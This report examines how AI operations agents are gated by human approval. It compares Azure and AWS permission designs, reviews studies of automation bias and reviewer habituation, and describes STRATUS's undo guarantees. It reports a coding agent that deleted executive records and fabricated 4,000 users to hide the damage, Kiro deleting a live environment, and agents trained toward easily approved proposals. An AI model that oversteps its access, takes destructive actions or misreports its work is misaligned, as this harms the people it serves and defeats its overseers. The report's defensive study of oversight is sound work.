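Huang describes this as a gap between three levels. People authorise a task, systems check individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record could show "forty-seven green lights" without showing what they led to. Huang's main example is an investor who was building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. According to Huang, no single step had triggered a hard stop.

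In the server example, the problem does not appear in any one request, so better individual reviews would not fix it. The gate needs a limit on the total, such as a minimum of 16 servers in service, and each dry run should use the state the system will be in once all approved actions have taken effect. The gate should also show the engineer what colleagues have approved in the last hour. Greenlight addresses a related problem. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that it looks for combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action. That analysis can find a dangerous pair of permissions before an incident, but counting the servers left at 14:40 requires live data.

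### Permission and approval in Azure SRE Agent

Permission determines whether an agent can perform an action, while approval is a person's decision that it should do so now. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent keeps the two separate and needs both before it can make a change that is subject to review.

The agent has its own identity, which by default can only read. A customer can let it change a single resource, a group of resources, or everything in a subscription (a customer's billing and management unit). If the agent has permission and is in review mode, it proposes an Azure change and waits. In autonomous mode, it makes the change at once and reports afterwards. If it lacks permission, it asks a user for temporary access to act on that user's behalf, even in autonomous mode. This brings a person into the decision, but it also means the agent can act beyond a narrow role, because a user with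 broad access can lend it some of that access during an incident.

Only people with the administrator role for the agent can approve its actions. Teams therefore need to make sure that whoever is on call has that role. Otherwise, an engineer who understands a payment service, for example, may be unable to approve a repair to it.

The approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, guided by its own reasoning and the team's instructions. It can also start workflows in other systems such as GitHub. If the payment team deploys its software through one of those systems, a rollback might not produce an approval request, even though it would affect every payment. Microsoft offers separate controls for checking such calls, called hooks and tool access policies. A team should test a harmless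 rollback to find out which actions the approval gate stops.

The default settings can also mislead. In Microsoft's documentation as of June 2026, review is the agent-wide default, but it applies only where a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own. New incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous. A team could see "Review" on the settings page, add a plan for production incidents and end up with an agent that acts without asking for approval, provided it has write permission. Microsoft itself recommends review mode for production incidents, so the default for response plans is hard to defend.

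### How AWS limits its agent

AWS was slower to let its agent make changes. In December 2025, it advised customers to give the agent, then called DevOps Agent and now AWS Ops Agent, read-only permissions. It added write actions on August 25, 2026, under the name "directed actions". According to AWS's *What's new*, directed actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and each approval can be traced to the person who gave it. AWS says requests include the exact operation, its target and the steps for reversing the operation, and that a safety check takes place before the action runs.

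Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature shortly after its release and quotes the official guide on how permissions work. The customer creates a role that limits what the agent can do. The standard role excludes little besides services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, but the agent never gets all of the role's permissions. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation on the resources involved, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains.

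In Takayama's first test, a demonstration application could not reach its database because a firewall rule was missing. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule. The role allowed the change, but the operation wasn't on AWS's list, so it did not run. In the second test, the application had lost a network route. Takayama approved the repair, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The first test shows that the list works as a separate limit from the role, and that it can block a correct and fairly simple repair. Two demonstrations are too few to establish how reliable the product is.

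| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at first | Read-only | Read-only until the customer enables changes |
| Changes without approval | Possible in autonomous mode | Not possible through directed actions |
| Access used for a change | The agent's own identity, or temporary access on a user's behalf | Temporary credentials for the approved operation |
| Deleting resources | The agent refuses | The agent refuses, even after approval |
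| Changing permissions | Possible if the agent's role allows it | The standard role excludes it |

AWS's design is closer to the gate described above, because approving an action creates a temporary permission to perform it. Azure's design suits teams that want some repairs to run without anyone present. Both companies have concluded that deletions should be left to people, who can perform them with their own credentials.

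AWS also describes an arrangement in which the human approves code. Its operations agent passes a mitigation plan to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which edits the files that define the infrastructure and opens a pull request. A developer reviews it, and the normal deployment process then makes the change. The pull request shows reviewers exactly what will change, in a format they already use. In this arrangement, Kiro can execute commands without asking for confirmation, so the review protects production only if Kiro's credentials cannot change production directly.

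### The Kiro outage

Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* retells a *Financial Times* account of a December 2025 outage, which cited four people familiar with the matter. AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system without needing a second person's approval, which was normally required. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting disruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. One senior employee spoke of at least two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

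Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or with a manual action. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Its earlier statement to the *Financial Times* had said that the cause was user error "in both instances", so there may have been a second incident that did not affect AWS.

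A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. This leaves open whether Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, or whether someone had turned off the authorisation request. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never made it public.

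The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's explanation covers how Kiro was able to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could have done it too, and Amazon is right that the role needed fixing. But according to the *Financial Times*, Kiro also chose the repair, and an approval gate is supposed to put that choice before a person who can judge it. The outage therefore involved both an AI error and a user error.

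The gate lacked a separate identity for the agent, with its own narrow permissions, and an independent approver. Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, so a mistake in the engineer's role carried over to Kiro. If Kiro did ask for confirmation, it asked the engineer who had given it the work, and that engineer may have been thinking about the original problem rather than the whole environment. A colleague would have found it hard to overlook a request that began "delete the production environment". A ban on deletions, like the one AWS now applies to its operations agent, would have stopped the action without relying on anyone's attention.

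The published facts fit a simpler explanation of the outage than Huang's, which treats it as another case of harm building up across operations. Deleting a live environment is dangerous by itself, and an ordinary gate on single commands would have caught the deletion.

Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to production. A second person must therefore approve access again, but The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If a peer approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and an agent then uses that access, nobody has reviewed the agent's actions. To prevent this, peers would need to review each consequential action.

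A year later, AWS began to address the identity problem. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes IAM for Agents, a new service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that agents can then work without using an employee's permissions. At the same event, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that companies make agents less useful by having people approve each action individually, and presented Greenlight as the solution.

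AWS sells these services and benefits if customers hand more work to agents, but the argument is partly convincing for routine actions, where a good rule is faster than an engineer and isn't affected by fatigue. People still have to judge whether the rules are right, because Greenlight's mathematical logic can only establish that an agent obeys them.

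## How well people judge the actions agents propose

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses bad requests. In the payment incident, the on-call engineer has the authority to refuse the rollback and can open the evidence behind it, but might not notice that the diagnosis is wrong. In the two experiments closest to this situation, people who reviewed an agent's work let through 40% to 67% of the actions or verdicts they should have rejected, depending on the experiment and how the agent asked. These figures should be treated with caution because none of the reviewers were on-call engineers, and some would have made the same mistakes without any machine.

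### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its silence, over other available evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies the same weakness in language models, summarises two kinds of error it causes in people. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the on-call engineer approves the agent's proposed rollback although the graphs show memory filling on both versions of the payment service. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the engineer goes back to sleep because the agent closed the alert as harmless, although customers are already complaining.

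An approval gate can only prevent wrong actions. If an agent wrongly decides that nothing needs doing, it sends no request for anyone to review.

People can also trust a machine too little, often after many false alarms. The best reviewer is therefore the one whose trust matches the agent's reliability, rather than the one who refuses most often.

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how people would have done without the machine, because people get some hard cases wrong on their own. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without an AI system. In about 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, the system displayed a wrong prediction, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times. The unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of those 93 readings, so the matches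 overstate how often the system misled pathologists. The system turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times, while 477 readings went from wrong to correct.

### Professionals given wrong verdicts

The nearest equivalent to an on-call experiment comes from computer security. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts 25 suspicious emails each and based part of their pay on speed and accuracy. One group of 56 saw an agent's verdict on each email and could read its reasons. A control group of 52 worked without an agent. The remaining analysts received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

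The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching a plausible justification to each. Each analyst's queue included one dangerous email that the agent labelled safe and one harmless email that it labelled malicious. The table shows how often analysts reached the wrong answer.

| The email and the agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent | Wrong without the agent |
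|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, labelled malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, labelled safe | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Dangerous, labelled safe | 46% | 17% |

The last row is worrying because the share of analysts who missed a real threat nearly tripled when the agent wrongly called it "not malicious". Some of this deference was reasonable, since Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct. Analysts who believed that figure and were paid for speed had little reason to investigate.

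Bono concludes from the small difference in the third row that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This is plausible, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Analysts in both groups also got that email wrong about half the time, which suggests that reviewers may miss an error because the case is hard. If the same is true of wrong diagnoses, the 60% catch rate assumed in the earlier decision rule is slightly too high.

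Bono, who works for Microsoft, the agent's maker, recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent has cleared, which is how the product already works. The overall results favour the agent. In a scenario where the agent was only 80% accurate and analysts reviewed only the emails it flagged, 88% of the emails they called malicious were malicious, compared with 42% in the control group. But the control group caught 83% of the threats the agent had cleared. A company could use that ability by having analysts check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

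For an on-call engineer, the equivalent of a "safe" verdict is a line in the request such as "Slow database: contradicted". The engineer will naturally concentrate on the proposed rollback and may never question the explanations the agent has ruled out. If Bono's result carries over, engineers need to check those lines at least as much as the proposal.

No published experiment appears to have given on-call engineers deliberately wrong diagnoses and measured how often they approved the resulting repair. Google's trials of AI-generated hypotheses measured how quickly engineers restored service, not how often they believed a wrong hypothesis. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) gives a second-hand account, without numbers, of research in which correct AI diagnoses helped people considerably and incorrect ones left them worse off than if they had had no AI. In *Supporting Industrial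 Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners rated AI reports on why software tests had failed, but the researchers had no independently established answers to check them against, so a convincing but wrong report could have scored well.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A company could replay a past incident to two groups of engineers, give one group a wrong diagnosis and the other no diagnosis, and compare the repairs each group chooses.

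### People asked to approve every action

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the approval gate more directly, though with participants from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

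One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Average number of requests | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
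|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model filters the requests | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| People write rules beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Writing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points), even though it lets people think calmly before the agent starts. It also blocked less than the filtered design, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

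The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant when a request arrived. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests, and these approvals account for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, but later set the rule to "ask". Participants approved 24 of those actions.

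The experiment can't establish why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already protected themselves. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a team can't judge its approval gate by asking engineers whether they feel in control.

The headline figure of 40.3% probably overstates the danger a little, because it includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved and few would regret approving. Without that call, the figure is 32%. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. People in this group spent about eight seconds on each decision.

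The experiment has other limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, nothing real was at stake, and Yan assigned the last participants directly to the rule-writing group rather than at random. In the original random sample, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

Setting a permission to "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision until someone is busier, so it isn't a safe middle option for an operations team. In the simulation, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, yet only ten of 35 people chose it. This is another reason to ban an agent from deleting databases rather than have it ask for permission.

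### Would engineers do better?

Engineers would probably catch more errors than Yan's participants, at least when they check properly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies of automation bias, nine of which found it. Most of these nine used online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Results from online workers who gain nothing from careful checking are weak evidence of how engineers behave when their service is failing.

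*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with an AI adviser. When the adviser was wrong about an easy case, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did, after adjusting for age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

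The 7% and Bono's 46% measure different things, so the lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, while the 46% is a share of only the cases in which the agent had wrongly cleared a threat. The medical experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an engineer who receives a finished diagnosis has not.

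Expertise doesn't always help, either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who are about as familiar with grading as engineers are with log files. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

A bigger problem may be that engineers often approve actions without reviewing them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions this way more often than the others for six of seven types of action. They may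 use agents more or have other safeguards, and the survey relied on self-reports. Still, the results give no reason to expect developers to take more care when a system is important.

Developers are used to reading code, so they may review a repair more carefully when an agent proposes it as a code change. They may treat a request to run a command as an interruption, even when the command could do more harm.

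### Approval over many months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public code review records to study whether reviewers become less careful with practice, which experiments that last minutes can't show. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. They divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

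Reviewers approved 27.9% of agents' changes in the earliest tenth of reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Requests for corrections halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing the two extremes makes the change look large. When Yu and colleagues instead compared the first and second halves of each person's history, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

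Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, in which reviewers scrutinize less as they repeat the same kind of approval. But the code may have improved instead. All four main agents received updates during the period, and sensible reviewers approve more when they find less to object to. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so they cannot rule this out.

They argue that the fall in comments favours habituation, because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would keep inspecting just as closely. This is their weakest argument, because comments mostly point out problems and better code would also attract fewer of them. The fall therefore does little to distinguish habituation from justified trust.

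Two other findings are stronger. In a statistical model that included both the date and the reviewer's experience, approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. If the agents had simply improved, approval should have risen with the date, whoever was reviewing. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Neither finding is conclusive. Reviewers gain experience over time, which makes the effects of experience and date hard to separate, and experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks and so received better code.

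The study also does not show that harm resulted. Even the most experienced reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, and nobody checked whether the changes they approved were faulty. The study is good evidence that people change how they review agents' work, but only suggestive evidence that they review it worse.

Anthropic has reported that experienced users of its agents approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agents more often. Some of the apparent decline in scrutiny may therefore be people moving from approving each step to watching the whole job. For an infrastructure agent, this change is reasonable only if someone can interrupt an action before it does damage.

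Careless approval can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseeing agents weakens the overseer. It describes a feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as evidence of success and so train agents to produce proposals that are easy to approve. Google's method of collecting test data could have a similar problem. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the on-call engineer who declares an incident mitigated receives a suggested record of what fixed it and accepts, edits or rejects it. These responses become part of the data against which Google evaluates its agents. An engineer who accepts suggestions out of habit would let wrong ones into that data.

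### Losing the skill to judge

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why automating more of a job can make the remaining human part harder. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators of a highly automated system lose both their skills and their awareness of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

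According to InfoQ, incident responders expect that if agents fix the routine failures, engineers will get less practice and be left with the unusual ones. Engineers would also join after the agent's first investigation, so they would know less about the incident than if they had handled it from the start. They would still be responsible for the decisions but become less able to make them confidently.

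A 2024 conference presentation published by USENIX, a computing association, reports that people had to intervene in 75% of incidents involving automation. The true share may be lower, because companies are less likely to write up incidents that software resolved unnoticed. The automation in those incidents was also mostly older than today's agents.

Google draws a very different conclusion from the growth of automation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that cannot keep up with the scale of Google's systems. They want engineers to become "architects of AI safety", who set limits for agents, choose the data for testing them and govern their behaviour. They also expect line-by-line review of AI-written code to lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping, and would rather people reviewed designs, intentions and policies.

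Google is right about some skills. An engineer who has forgotten the exact commands for moving traffic out of a data centre has lost little if a tested tool does it safely. Practising those commands by hand would take time away from improving the tool.

But Google's own arrangements depend on engineers who can diagnose failures. AI Operator passes an incident to a person when it can't find the cause. Engineers also redirect its investigations, verify the correct answers to past incidents, and decide whether draining a group of servers is safe, all of which require knowing how the system fails. People usually learn this by handling failures, including routine ones. Google doesn't explain how an engineer who has never diagnosed an outage would learn it.

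The research on skill loss doesn't settle the disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, but much of this work concerns tasks like essay writing rather than incident response. Research on returning to manual control after automation fails is more relevant and supports Bainbridge. It seems sensible to let manual repair skills decline where the tools are reliable, but to protect diagnostic skills.

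### Remedies that researchers have tested elsewhere

Sending engineers fewer requests is the most popular remedy. It clearly saves time, but it is less certain that it makes people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who received 10 requests instead of 18 approved slightly more of the overreaching actions, although a session of a few minutes was probably too short for fatigue to develop. Also, if an agent improves and a filter removes the easy cases, a reviewer might approve a hundred sound requests before seeing a bad one, and by then may no longer be looking for it. The better argument for fewer requests is that engineers can spend their limited time reviewing the failover instead of 20 harmless restarts.

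Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this approach reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues report that the same research found people may dislike systems designed this way. The extra step also takes minutes during an outage. A simple version for the payment team would show the engineer the graphs first, ask which of three explanations they fit, and then reveal the agent's choice. The delay would be worthwhile for a database failover but not for restarting one server.

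Longer explanations can worsen people's judgment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews experiments in which an explanation made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right. Showing the system's confidence helped people adjust how much they trusted it, but did not make their decisions more accurate, because they still couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

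*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the problem alone. This is the best-supported reason for attaching a saved query to each claim in an approval request. With the query, an engineer can open the graph of memory use by software version in a few seconds, but finding that comparison unaided might take ten minutes. If the request instead offers only a fluent paragraph about why the agent is 95% sure, the engineer has nothing to check.

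Training people about AI errors may not help them judge when to rely on AI. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants debugged an AI system to learn where it went wrong but did not become significantly better at knowing when to rely on it.

### An independent reviewer

An engineer who asks an agent for help has an interest in finishing the job, as the Kiro outage suggests. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. But a team could take this too far by sending requests to someone who has no stake in the repair and knows nothing about the service.

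*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, compared ways of approving software changes, using research by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that surveys software professionals. Organisations that required approval from an external body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service. Their change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in production, was no lower.

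This is a correlation in survey data, so it doesn't prove that external approval is useless. Organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to require it, and might have had even more failures without it. The surveys also covered ordinary changes by people rather than emergency repairs by agents. But the result makes sense, because an outsider who sees a summary of a change can check whether the form is complete, not whether the change is right. The best reviewer for the payment rollback is probably an engineer from the payment team who didn't start the agent's investigation. At night, when only one engineer may be awake, the team could reserve this second opinion for actions like a failover.

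### Remedies without a direct test

Planted test cases, rotation and practice without AI could all plausibly help, but no published trial seems to have tested any of them with engineers who approve an agent's repairs.

| Remedy | What the payment team would do | Reason to expect a benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Send engineers an occasional request based on a wrong diagnosis, which the gate discards even if they approve it | It measures directly whether people catch errors | It takes up attention and can feel like surveillance |
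| Rotation | Limit how many weeks in a row one person approves the agent's requests | It interrupts long runs of routine approvals | A newcomer may know less about the service |
| Practice without AI | Have engineers diagnose a staged or replayed failure with the agent switched off | It exercises the skill they need when the agent fails | It takes engineers' time away from other work |

Rotation would have to take people off approving agents' work altogether, not just move them from one agent to another. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, Yu and colleagues found that approval rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. This small comparison suggests that a reviewer who has relaxed with one agent will be relaxed with the next.

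Practice should concentrate on the incidents that agents are likely to get wrong. Practicing a familiar server restart by hand would preserve the kind of skill that Google is willing to lose. A better exercise would be a disk that fails intermittently, or an overload that continues after its cause has gone. The team could also run some exercises with the agent switched on and confidently wrong, which would also serve as the missing experiment on on-call engineers.

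Planted cases should come first, because without them a team has no good way to tell whether the other remedies work. The approval rate is a poor substitute, since it rises both when an agent improves and when its reviewers stop paying attention. Response time is misleading too. In the code-review study, the median wait grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue for longer, while comments became rarer. A more useful signal is whether the engineer opened any of the evidence before approving, which the gate can record automatically. But an engineer who knows about the measurement can open every link without reading anything.

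The planted requests should contain mistakes that agents actually make, such as blaming the checkout service for a delay that it only recorded. They should arrive during quiet working hours or in exercises, because a false request during a real outage would waste time when engineers can least spare it. If engineers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 cases, so a small team would do better to pool its results with other teams than to rank individual engineers.

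## Carrying out the approved action, checking it and undoing it

Engineers will approve some bad repairs, and a good repair can still fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen. How much harm results depends on how the team carries out the repair. In the payment incident, the on-call engineer approves the rollback at 14:33. The plan is to replace version 5.3 of the payment service with version 5.2 on 12 of the 20 servers, two at a time.

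### Two servers first

A separate execution service, which holds the credentials the agent lacks, performs the rollback. After a last check of the preconditions, it stops the rollout of 5.3 and replaces the first two servers, which carry about 10% of payments. If 5.2 fails to start on them, perhaps because someone has deleted a configuration file it needs, most customers won't notice. The service lets the two servers handle real traffic for a minute and continues the rollback only if they return no more errors than the other servers.

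The wait before checking a repair has to suit the fault, and one repair may need several postconditions with different waits. A minute is enough to notice that a server is rejecting payments, but far too short to confirm that the memory problem has gone. Replacing a server empties its memory, so the pair would look healthy at 14:36 even if the service had reinstalled 5.3 by mistake. If 5.3 takes three hours and 20 minutes to raise memory use from 47% to 91%, it adds about two percentage points in ten minutes, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

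| When | Postcondition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| For a minute after each pair | The replaced servers return no more errors than the others | Stop, and put 5.3 back on that pair |
| 14:49 to 14:59 | Payment calls average under 100 milliseconds, and checkout meets its objective | Investigate again |
| By 15:10 | The queues behind the payment service are back to their usual length | Investigate again |
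| Until 18:30 | Memory use on the replaced servers levels off near 47% | Reopen the incident |

### Why a successful command is not enough

The deployment system may correctly report that every server runs 5.2 while checkout is still failing.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that repairs cloud services without human approval. In one test, part of an application was running the wrong program file. Kubernetes showed all the pods (the units in which it runs software) as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS found the problem because it checked requests as well as pods. After it corrected the file, the next 120 requests all succeeded.

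An incident may continue even after its original trigger is removed. Clark and colleagues created a failure in which a hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second, gives up on connections after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief burst of processor load makes requests time out, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the burst has ended. Similarly, after the payment rollback, checkout's retries could still slow every call even though all 20 servers have plenty of free memory.

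Alerts alone are a poor test of recovery. A restart would clear the payment alert for an hour or two without fixing anything. An alert can also stay on after a successful repair because of a different fault. In the overlapping failures that Tian and colleagues created, 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault.

Tian and colleagues usually credit a repair only if the symptom disappears and stays away. The agent must also have acted before the benchmark removed the fault. Real incidents need a similar precaution, since payment calls might speed up at 14:45 because fewer people are shopping. While the rollback is half finished, the execution service can compare servers on 5.2 with servers still on 5.3 under the same traffic. A difference would rule out the drop in shoppers as the explanation. Either the older version or the restart could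 still have caused it, so the memory check continues until 18:30.

### Complete, undo or investigate again

If all the postconditions hold, the repair is complete. If some fail, Zhao and colleagues recommend undoing the change. This is right for the check on the first pair of servers, but too simple for the later checks. If retries are keeping the payment service overloaded, undoing the rollback would reinstall the faulty release while the service is still overloaded. It would be better to keep 5.2, investigate again and propose a limit on retries as a new action with its own approval.

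The decision to undo should therefore depend mainly on whether the action did harm. An action that made no difference is usually worth undoing too. If the agent adds five servers and nothing improves, the extra servers still put load on the database, and the next investigator has one more change to consider.

The original approval should cover the undo plan. Otherwise, the first two servers could keep rejecting payments while the execution service waits for the engineer to answer a second request. The execution service could follow an approved undo plan at any authority level. Google lists the ability to reverse a harmful action among the powers of its level 4 agents, but following a plan that a person has already approved takes much less judgement than level 4 requires.

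### How STRATUS undoes its own changes

STRATUS has four agents, for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A fixed program decides which agent runs next, while language models decide how to investigate and what to repair. The undo agent just works through a list of saved states.

The mitigation agent groups its commands into a transaction, a term from databases for a set of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Chen and colleagues judge each transaction by a severity score:

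*severity = w₁ × number of alerts + w₂ × number of broken service agreements + w₃ × number of unhealthy machines*

The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Each transaction has three steps:

1. Record the state of the system before the first command.
2. Run the commands, up to a maximum of 20.
3. Measure the severity again. Keep the changes if the system has not crashed and *severity after ≤ severity before*. Otherwise, undo all of them.

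This guarantees that, between transactions, severity is never higher than when STRATUS detected the failure, a property Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. They prove it by induction. Reading does not change the system, a transaction that STRATUS keeps cannot have raised the severity, and undoing a transaction returns the system to its state before that transaction. So if the limit holds before a step, it also holds after it.

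Severity may rise during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a bad software image raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change, which returns severity to 15. The intermediate values, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 before STRATUS undid the change.

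The rule also allows severity to stay the same, so STRATUS can keep a change that achieved nothing. The guarantee therefore limits harm but does not ensure recovery. Before it declares success, STRATUS separately checks that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and the system's components are healthy.

Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the object it is about to alter on a stack. To undo a transaction, it restores the saved states in reverse order, because a later change may depend on an earlier one. If it had raised the payment servers' memory limit and then reduced checkout's retries, it would restore the retries first. Kubernetes makes this easier because operators describe the state they want and the platform works towards it, so STRATUS can often resubmit the old description. STRATUS rejects actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving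 a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

### Three ways the guarantee can fail

The proof depends on three assumptions, and the payment service could break each of them.

STRATUS assumes that only one agent or person changes the system at a time. A lock enforces this among its own agents, but it doesn't stop an engineer or another company's agent from making changes. Suppose STRATUS records the checkout service's settings at 14:40 and then changes the number of retries. At 14:42 a colleague edits the same settings to switch off a broken payment method. If severity has risen by 14:44, STRATUS restores the settings from 14:40, which switches the broken payment method back on.

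It also assumes faithful undo, meaning that undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly. If the agent resends payments that were stuck in a queue and charges 300 customers twice, restoring the queue won't return their money and might cause a third charge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is impractical when actions affect an application's own data or anything outside the system. The usual alternative is a compensating action, such as a refund. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that this works only if someone has written the compensating action and the system can reconstruct the earlier state. The survey also warns that restoring an agent from a saved state can revive permissions that should have lapsed. A payment agent restored to its 14:35 state must not be able to use the rollback approval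 again, so the record that the approval has been used should be stored outside the agent.

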